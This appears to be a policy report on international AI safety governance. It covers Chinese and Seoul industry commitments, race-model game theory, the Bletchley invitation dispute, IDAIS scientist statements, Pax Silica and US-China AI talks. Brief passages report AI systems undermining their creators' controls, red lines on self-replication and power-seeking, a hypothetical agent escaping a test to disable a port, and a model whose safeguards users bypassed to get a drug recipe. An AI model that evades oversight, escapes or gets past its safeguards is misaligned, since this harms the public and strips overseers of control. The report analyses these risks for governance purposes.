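In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate text, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance of China, a consortium guided by the country's industry ministry, led the effort. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that belongs to the same ministry, announced it.

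The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, the start-up whose model drew worldwide attention the following month. The English translation in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists DeepSeek as "Beijing DeepQuest". Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, and are the only companies committed to both the Chinese and the Seoul texts.

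The Chinese companies promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and research frontier safety. Much of this resembles the Seoul text. Singer found some identical language and thinks the Seoul Commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also describes the two as close.

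The Chinese commitments differ most from the Seoul text where that text is most demanding. The Chinese companies promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but did not promise to stop developing or deploying a model that exceeds them. They also planned to focus their testing of large models on general abilities such as reasoning, and on performance in fields such as education, health care, finance and law. Such testing would detect bad medical advice, but might well miss a model's ability to help someone make a weapon.

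Singer suggests an economic reason for the missing red lines. In his view, Beijing wanted to show it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and a promise to halt development would have signaled the opposite. His explanation is plausible, but the companies have not explained the omission themselves.

The Chinese text goes further in other respects. Its signatories promised more on data and infrastructure security, and they agreed to take appropriate safety measures when they release open-source models. The open-source promise matters because several signatories publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and a developer cannot take back a model after releasing it.

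The Chinese commitments may also carry more weight in China than their voluntary status suggests. Singer points out that recommendations and a pledge the same alliance issued in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might reasonably expect its promises to become law. Companies abroad would find it harder to check whether it kept them.

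### Companies at the Shanghai conference

China also hosts its own large annual meeting, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, which is separate from the summit series. It combines a trade fair with a high-level meeting on AI governance, and many more Chinese developers attend it than attend the summits.

American frontier developers are harder to find there. The speakers announced for July 2025 included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, according to a press preview that the blog Awesome Capital (2025) reposted. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, and executives from the European industrial companies Siemens and Schneider Electric were also due to speak. Schmidt had left Google years earlier, so his inclusion isn't evidence that the company took part.

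The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that the July 2026 conference drew 432 foreign speakers and official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. The city government's earlier *WAIC 2026 takes AI beyond conference halls* (2026) announced that the prominent foreign guests would be scientists such as Bengio and Richard Sutton.

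None of these people represented OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. It is unclear whether any of those companies attended in either year, since a company can send researchers or sales staff without putting anyone on the main stage.

### Leading developers that never signed at Seoul

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not among the 20 Seoul signatories. The table compares them with Tencent and with the three Chinese companies that signed.

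| Chinese developer | On the Bletchley list (2023) | Seoul Commitments | Chinese industry commitments (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | Not among the first 17 |
| Tencent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhipu AI | No | Since 2024 | Yes |
| MiniMax | No | Since 2025 | Yes |
| 01.AI | No | Since 2025 | Yes |

Singer had hoped in January 2025 that more Chinese companies would sign by the time of the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI did, but DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba, which he had counted among the companies pushing the frontier of AI, did not. He also mentioned an earlier DeepSeek model whose safeguards users could easily get around. It had reportedly given one user a recipe for methamphetamine.

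Moonshot's absence matters more now than it did then. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, the company unveiled Kimi K3, an open-source model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Caixin Global's *At WAIC, China's AI Boom Runs Into Commercial Reality* (2026) reports that one testing platform ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single ranking may overstate a model's ability, but several experts also told DW that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had narrowed or even closed the gap with American models on some tests.

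Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.2, promised at Seoul not to release a model if it could not bring the model's risks below its thresholds. Moonshot made no such promise at Seoul, and it was not among the first signatories of the Chinese commitments.

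## The case for including every leading developer, rivals among them

People who want every leading developer in the same agreement worry about cases like Zhipu and Moonshot, where one company has joined and the other hasn't. A dangerous model can hurt people far from the company that built it, even if the developers in their own country are careful. A developer outside an agreement can also gain by skipping the precautions that members take.

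One reason to include every leading developer is that harm from AI can cross borders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in July 2026, describes AI as a technology that "does not respect borders", so that misuse or a malfunction in one place can cause harm anywhere. Open-weight models are the clearest example. The Singapore text puts the best of them 3 to 12 months behind the frontier and warns that users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. Hackers could use such a model to attack a hospital in Leeds even if a lab in California would have refused to help them.

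The cost of precautions is harder to estimate, but most people who model AI races assume it is real. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers pay a cost that unsafe ones avoid, and they also work more slowly. In a race, the lost time may matter more than the money.

### A worked example

A game with invented numbers shows how an outsider can undermine an agreement. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test their models properly before release. Each cell lists what A gets, then what B gets.

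| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 4, 4 | −0.5, 6.5 |
| **A skips** | 6.5, −0.5 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by testing and 6.5 by skipping. If B skips, A gets −0.5 by testing and 2 by skipping. A does better by skipping either way, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both tested.

In either case, testing leaves the developer that does it worse off by 2.5 and the other developer better off by 4.5, because the other faces a slower rival and a smaller chance of a disaster. An agreement that sets a penalty above 2.5 for skipping tests can therefore solve the problem, since each developer then does better by testing, whatever it expects the other to do.

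If there is also a third developer that has not joined, any member that tests loses 2 to it, because customers will not wait for the tested model. A member that skips testing loses nothing to it.

| With an outsider | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 2, 2 | −2.5, 6.5 |
| **A skips** | 6.5, −2.5 | 2, 2 |

A member now gives up 4.5 by testing, so the penalty has to be above 4.5 to keep members honest. Members also no longer have a commercial reason to sign the agreement, because two members that both test get 2 each, the same as if both skipped.

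This simplified example assumes that somebody can impose the penalty, which no summit text provides for, and that cheats are always caught. If inspectors caught only half of them, the penalties would have to double, to 5 and 9. It also has the developers choose once, at the same time, whereas real developers release models every few months and could punish a cheat by dropping their own tests next time. The threat of this might hold an agreement together without a formal penalty.

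The outsider matters here only because it hurts members that test their models more than it hurts members that skip testing. If it took 2 from every member, whether or not they tested, the penalty needed would stay at 2.5. An outsider whose models are far behind the frontier, or whose customers insist on tested products anyway, poses little threat to the agreement. Getting the outsider to sign achieves nothing by itself, because if it still skips its tests, it takes the same 2 from its rivals as before.

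A penalty would have to matter to developers in several countries. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests making market access depend on compliance with global standards. Governments could apply such a rule to developers that want to sell abroad, even if they never signed anything. The rule would have less effect on open-weight models, which people can download without buying.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model

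The worked example sets its payoffs by hand. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, instead calculated how much safety competing teams would give up under different conditions. Their model has four main quantities:

- **The number of teams**, *n*, all trying to build the first very powerful AI.
- **Capability**, *c*, which is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ* (mu). When *μ* is high, skill mostly decides who wins. When it is low, a team can overtake a better one by taking risks.
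- **Safety**, *s*, which each team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- **Enmity**, *e*, which is how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

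The calculation is shortest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be less safe if it did, so it also loses *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

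When each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1, so it takes the most risk when a rival is close behind.

The table gives the risk of disaster from these formulas when *μ* is 2.

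| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity never raises the risk. Adding teams usually does, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. For example, at a *μ* of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

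Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the world is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Telling teams about their rivals' capabilities as well as their own often increases the danger, though it can reduce it when both enmity and *μ* are low.

### What the race model implies for participation

The model's result on enmity is its best support for inviting rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology, running joint projects or agreeing on common aims. Rivals can hardly do any of these without meeting. The model cannot show that a two-day summit lowers enmity, and whether past summits have done so is a separate question.

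The *n* in the model counts teams in the race, so the result on the number of teams is not a reason to invite fewer developers to a summit. Moonshot, for example, is in the race whether or not anyone invites it to Geneva. If anything, the result supports mergers and joint projects, which would leave fewer teams competing.

The result on information counts against wider participation, or at least against some activities, such as comparing test results, which shows developers how close their rivals are. This matters less because public rankings already give developers a fair idea of one another's abilities, so the safest case in the table, where developers lack this information, is no longer available.

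The model covers only information about capability, so it gives no reason to object to companies publishing their safety frameworks.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider an agreement that covers only some teams, but its effect can be calculated from their assumptions. Suppose there are two teams, *μ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own or the other's capability. If they race, the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team binds itself to total safety and the other knows it, the other team's best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, and the risk falls to about 12%. The careful team also does better, because its rival has less need to take risks. In this version a partial agreement is well worthwhile, and bringing in the last team removes the remaining 12%. But the careful team would still be tempted to cheat, so its promise must be one it cannot secretly break.

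This argument depends on a disaster hurting everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the race model gives every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, whoever caused it. In *To regulate or not*, by contrast, the risk falls only on the careless developer. If that were true of the worst risks, an outsider's recklessness would mostly harm the outsider itself, and much of the case for including it would disappear.

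Fear of a shared disaster may not be enough to keep developers from racing. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors keep racing however large the catastrophe is, because they lose so much by coming second. This strengthens the case for an agreement with penalties over one that relies on developers' good sense.

Other researchers doubt that racing is worthwhile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs that its opponents assume in the prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing raises several risks, provokes rivals into racing too, and brings smaller rewards than supporters of racing expect. If this is right, a developer gains less by skipping precautions than the worked example assumes, and a smaller penalty would be enough to deter it.

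### The dispute over inviting China to Bletchley Park

In 2023 the British government had to decide whether to invite China, the most important rival, to its AI safety summit. By then, allegations of Chinese spying in Parliament had strained relations, and Rishi Sunak had confronted the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, at the G20 summit in India.

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, justified inviting China by its standing in AI technology. LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row* quotes him describing a policy of protecting British institutions, aligning with partners and engaging with China "where it is in the UK's national interest". This is a diplomatic version of the coordination argument, in which Britain could want China at the summit without trusting or approving of it.

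The best-known critic of China's invitation was Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister and a member of his own party. She wrote to him the week before the summit and asked him to withdraw it. Others likened the government's stance to "appeasement", according to *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023).

Truss objected on security grounds, saying that Beijing sees AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes her comparing the invitation with the 2020 decision to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. Dowden, Sunak's deputy, had made that decision.

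Truss also objected on grounds of legitimacy. Taking part in a summit gives a government some standing as a responsible power, and she did not think China's government had earned it. She wrote that China had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions". Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) adds that she stressed the need to work with allies.

Liz Truss's third complaint was that China would act in bad faith. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quotes her saying that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit.

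The comparison with Huawei is the weakest of these points. Huawei's equipment sat inside British networks and handled British data, whereas a delegate at a summit learns only what the others choose to tell him. The hosts could limit what he heard by holding separate sessions, and Dowden's remark about sessions for "like-minded countries" suggests they did. But excluding a rival from serious discussions also makes its presence less useful for coordination.

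The objection about legitimacy is harder to answer, because the worked example and the race model don't cover it. Someone who thinks it wrong to honour a repressive government will not change their mind just because doing so lowers the risk of an accident. Supporters of engagement can reply that enemies have cooperated before. A group of Chinese and Western scientists made this point in Beijing a few months later, recalling that coordination between scientists and governments helped avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War.

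The usual reply to the charge of bad faith is that an agreement should not depend on good faith. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong Ting calls for scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out which capabilities to test and what evidence to demand before a system is deployed, and to design independent checks that do not expose trade secrets. Dong admits that verification cannot make the technology apolitical. Still, verification answers Truss better than any assurance of Chinese sincerity could, and it would apply equally to American companies, whose promises nobody checks either.

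*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the California research institute MIRI, offers a different kind of reply by collecting statements from Chinese leaders, including Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". These statements show that AI governance has the attention of China's top leaders. They are weak evidence against Truss, though, because she did not claim that China would refuse to make promises.

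Sunak seems to have got through the controversy. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, an assessment for the London think tank the Institute for Government, Gill noted that Elon Musk had called China's involvement "essential". The summit did not test Truss's prediction, because the Bletchley Declaration contained little that a government could be shown to have broken.

### What Chinese and Western scientists have agreed

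Scientists from the rival countries have gone further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023, when the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell brought together colleagues from China and the West. They met near Oxford shortly before the Bletchley summit and called for coordinated global action on AI safety. Four more dialogues have followed.

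In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines, things that no AI system should be able to do. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* lists several: a system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, take actions to unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. These are much more specific than anything governments had endorsed at Bletchley.

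Some of the signatories worked for developers. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, among those who signed in Beijing. Two months later, Zhipu signed at Seoul. The dialogue may have contributed to that decision, or Zhang may simply have been open to both.

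In IDAIS's Venice statement of September 2024, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, the scientists asked states to support AI safety institutes, prepare jointly for emergencies and fund research into independent verification. They also wanted developers to show that their systems were safe, with outside audits. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed the statement.

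The statement from the Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 was more urgent. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had treated the dangers as mostly in the future. In Shanghai, the signatories warned that some existing systems already showed an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' controls. They called for safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. The signatories included Bowman again, along with Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun.

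The latest statement came from London in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises its warning that, within a year, people outside government who have minimal technical skill will be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now. The scientists expect biological misuse to follow soon after. They asked states to recognise a common threat and commit to preventing it together by protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on frontier models and evaluating those models better.

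The emphasis on criminals and terrorists may make agreement easier, because Washington and Beijing have little to gain from either group getting such tools. In the worked example, a developer whose own country would suffer from the misuse of its model would keep more of the benefit of testing, so it would lose less than 2.5 by testing and a smaller penalty would be enough.

The Singapore Consensus is a separate project on research priorities. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first edition, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The 2026 edition followed a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May with participants from 13 countries.

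Its contributors looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that competitors can share without giving up much. They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which are rivals but cooperate on aviation safety. Their examples for AI include risk thresholds, evaluation methods, risk management standards and some ways of verifying promises. They also want research into hardware that would let a company, or even a state, prove it is keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. If that worked, it would answer much of the objection about bad faith.

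The contributors to the 2026 edition include employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and of four Chinese companies that did not sign at Seoul: Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. G42 of the UAE had one contributor, and South Korea's AI safety institute had two. They all took part as individuals, so their participation does not commit their employers to anything.

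The contributors could probably agree so readily in part because a researcher at Alibaba, for example, can endorse better tests for biological risk without having to delay a product. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's text acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. No one from DeepSeek or Moonshot was on the list of contributors.

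## The case for starting with a smaller group of states

To go further than the scientists who met in London and Singapore, governments have to ask developers to share secrets and delay products. This is a reason to start with only a few states. Some people would start with allies of the United States, which already trust one another with secrets. Others would start with the United States and China, which build most of the leading models.

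The United States is working with a small group of partners while also talking to China. On 15 November 2026 it signed a declaration on AI supply chains with nine partners. Four days later President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where AI risk was one of the topics.

### Why allies can share more

Testing a dangerous model properly requires secret information. To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, testers need the questions a real attacker would ask and the correct answers, and both should stay secret. If testers find a way around the model's safeguards, their notes would show others how to do the same. Developers also have to give testers access before release, when a stolen copy would be most valuable to a competitor. A government might share all this with two or three others whose officials it has worked with for decades, but it is unlikely to share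 it with ninety.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that sets up a classified procedure for deciding which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. US officials could discuss the classified details only with governments they trust to keep them secret.

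Allies also control much of the hardware. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make most of the equipment, memory and advanced chips that AI data centres depend on, and American companies design most of the chips. A group that includes these countries has some power over developers outside it, which no summit declaration provides.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The closest thing to a trusted group for safety testing is the international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models or study their risks. The leaders at Seoul had said they wanted such a network, and it first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but Kenya had taken part in the Bletchley testing session a year earlier.

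For the first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They found that small differences in method could change the results. It helps to know this before writing a threshold into an agreement, because the same model might pass in London and fail in Singapore. In 2025 members of the network tested models in ten languages, and then tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

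The Llama exercise needed little trust, since anyone can download the model. In late 2024, the British and American institutes took on the harder task of jointly testing new versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before release. Those tests are the best evidence that a small group can do what a large one can't, although they involved only two institutes.

These bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Testing continued under the new names. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic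 and OpenAI.

The June executive order may weaken CAISI's position. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of early access to models, and leaves CAISI's parent body with a consultative role. They say it is unclear whether CAISI's evaluations will connect to this new access. If they don't, CAISI may have less to share with the institutes in Tokyo and Ottawa.

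China is not a member of the network. A group of Chinese institutions presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, around the time of the Paris summit. Chinese developers can read whatever the network publishes, but none of them has to let the network's members test a model.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is a larger coalition with a different subject, the supply chains behind AI. AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* names the seven countries that signed its non-binding founding text: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* called a reliable supply chain "indispensable" to their economic security.

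Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads the initiative. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he said that opponents were using AI supply chains as "tools of political coercion". According to New India Abroad, he told a congressional committee that the question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and "who will be forced to depend on those who do".

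According to VOA (2026), the State Department said at the launch that it did not mean to isolate any one country. That is hard to reconcile with Helberg's talk of winning the AI race, or with the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026), which describes a coalition built to compete with China.

The coalition grew quickly. Ten partners joined at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought it to 24 members, by Tanner and colleagues' count. According to the list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), the other 14 were the founders and Finland, India, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the UAE. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. No African country is on either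 list.

At the same summit, the United States and 34 others signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which supports a pro-growth approach to AI. The practical work is about moving goods. In July the State Department offered grants of between $1 million and $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals by recording where the goods come from. It plans to test the system first with Panama's ports and customs authorities.

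Helberg convened the coalition meeting that produced the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November. Ten of the coalition's 24 members signed it: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

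The signatories agreed on what they need to protect. One part is sensitive technology, which covers goods, software, materials and knowledge. The other is critical infrastructure such as ports, power and computer networks. VOA reports that they also promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the State Department's announcement, lists five proposed working groups:

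- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation
- safe harbours and security hubs for supply chains
- the security and resilience of "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's preferred term for AI

The table compares the ten countries with the earlier groups on testing.

| Government | Bletchley testing session and Seoul leaders' declaration | Network of institutes, first meeting | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November |
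|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, France, EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany, Italy | Yes | Through the EU | No |
| Kenya | No | Yes | No |
| India, Israel, Qatar, UAE | No | No | Yes |

Six governments are in all three groups, so the United States has a fairly stable set of close partners on AI. But they trust one another with different things in each group. The San Francisco Declaration is meant to protect AI technology from theft, smuggling and sabotage. A member could honour all of it and still let a developer release a model that helps people make weapons. The working group on security and resilience might address that problem, though its title could equally refer to guarding data centres.

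In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the usual criticisms of the coalition: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. He still defends it as the best placed of similar groupings. He may be right about supply chains, but Canada's absence is awkward for safety, because Canada belongs to the network of institutes and is home to Cohere, which signed the Seoul Commitments.

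### Why Washington rejects global governance

The Trump administration prefers small groups partly because it dislikes the alternative, global governance of AI. Its adviser Michael Kratsios rejected such governance in New Delhi, The Brussels Times reported. American officials have given three main reasons for this position.

Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could paralyse AI's development and would do most harm to the countries now in the lead (Camp and Bachman, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2025). Trump has long insisted that regulation would hold back American companies and help China take the lead (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Kratsios also objected that AI could not bring a better future under bureaucracy and centralised control.

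The worry about slowing down applies to any rule, including a national one, so it is no reason to prefer ten countries to a hundred. The worry about China applies only to rules that don't bind Chinese developers equally, so it is a reason to include China in the agreement. Only the objection to centralised control applies specifically to global bodies, and no summit text so far has given such a body any power over a developer.

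The administration has not withdrawn completely from wider meetings. The United States took part at working level when all 193 UN member states met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty.

The administration does not object to American standards spreading abroad. In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that Washington would build "US best practices, US values" into AI safeguards and "then roll those out to the world". A small group suits this aim because the United States can settle the terms with a few partners and invite others to accept them later.

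### The case for a deal between the two largest powers

The alternative is to start with the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, so an agreement between them would cover about 90% of it. The top three models in the July ranking that Caixin reported were also American or Chinese.

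An agreement between two governments is also easier to manage than one among many, because it has only one pair that might distrust each other, compared with 45 pairs among ten governments. In the worked example of developers deciding whether to test, a rival outside the agreement raised the penalty needed to keep members honest. A coalition of American allies would face such a rival in China, while a deal between the United States and China would not yet face an outsider as close to the frontier.

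The two governments could want such a deal even if they dislike each other. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) pointed out that out-of-control AI or terrorist attacks using AI could hurt both countries. Crisis communication may be more useful between rivals than between friends. If an American developer's AI agent escaped from a test and disabled the computers of a Chinese port, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack, and a call from Washington might help. Canadian officials would be much less likely to suspect an attack if the same thing happened at one of their ports.

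The United States and China already had official talks on AI to build on. Camp and Bachman, writing for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, trace these talks back to November 2023, when the two governments recognised the need for them. The first formal dialogue took place in Geneva six months later. Camp and Bachman call the results modest. The main one was the agreement between Presidents Xi and Biden in November 2024 not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. They suggested widening the agreement into talks on military AI and putting AI high on the agenda of a leaders' summit.

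### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. The first was in Beijing in May, shortly after Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious software vulnerabilities that banks rushed to fix. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that the delegations talked about guardrails. Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from getting the most powerful models.

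Bessent also said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI. His claim is hard to test because the United States has led throughout. China had already called for international cooperation at Bletchley in 2023, so it was willing to talk well before Mythos.

The discussion had moved on to accidents by 20 September, when Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. It would let each country flag AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). The talks left out chip export controls, and Beijing had not said whether it accepted the idea, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

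It accepted within the week. Xi was in Washington for a three-day visit, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet also announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

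The channel is the most solid result of the three meetings because the Chinese government confirmed it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications. The White House called the dialogue the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, while China's statement called it the China-US AI Dialogue. The different names show how readily each side presents a shared result in its own terms, though they hardly matter for safety.

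Trump also said after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". An incident channel doesn't require either side to slow AI development, which is probably why they could agree on it so quickly.

### Whether the incident channel works

As of mid-November 2026, the emergency mechanism Bessent had discussed with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, was not yet operational, according to a VOA report citing Reuters. Senior officials had mostly been contacting one another directly. In their reported remarks after the Shenzhen meeting, neither Trump nor Bessent said the channel had opened.

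The September announcement gave no starting date and did not settle which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. These are the hard parts, because a government may not want to admit that one of its developers has lost control of a model, especially to the rival most likely to exploit the news. Without an agreed list of reportable incidents, it can always decide that a particular incident doesn't qualify.

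Bessent described the next steps in a speech in New York in the second week of November. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue would cover serious incidents and ways to test advanced models before release, with no commitment to slow development. Bessent warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

Sharing test methods may be about as much as the US government can offer at present. Developers give it early access to American models voluntarily, and the June executive order rules out any mandatory licence or approval. American officials can't promise China that every dangerous model will be tested if they have no power to require testing at home.

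### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The third meeting took place on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes it as friendly and about an hour long. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to make progress on than AI or chips.

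Two results concern AI, and both are vague. The better known is the agreement between the US and China on guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) doesn't attribute the phrase "minimum guardrails" to anyone, so it is weak evidence for that wording. Trump's own phrase the next day was "joint guardrails". KJZZ reports that no one has announced what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

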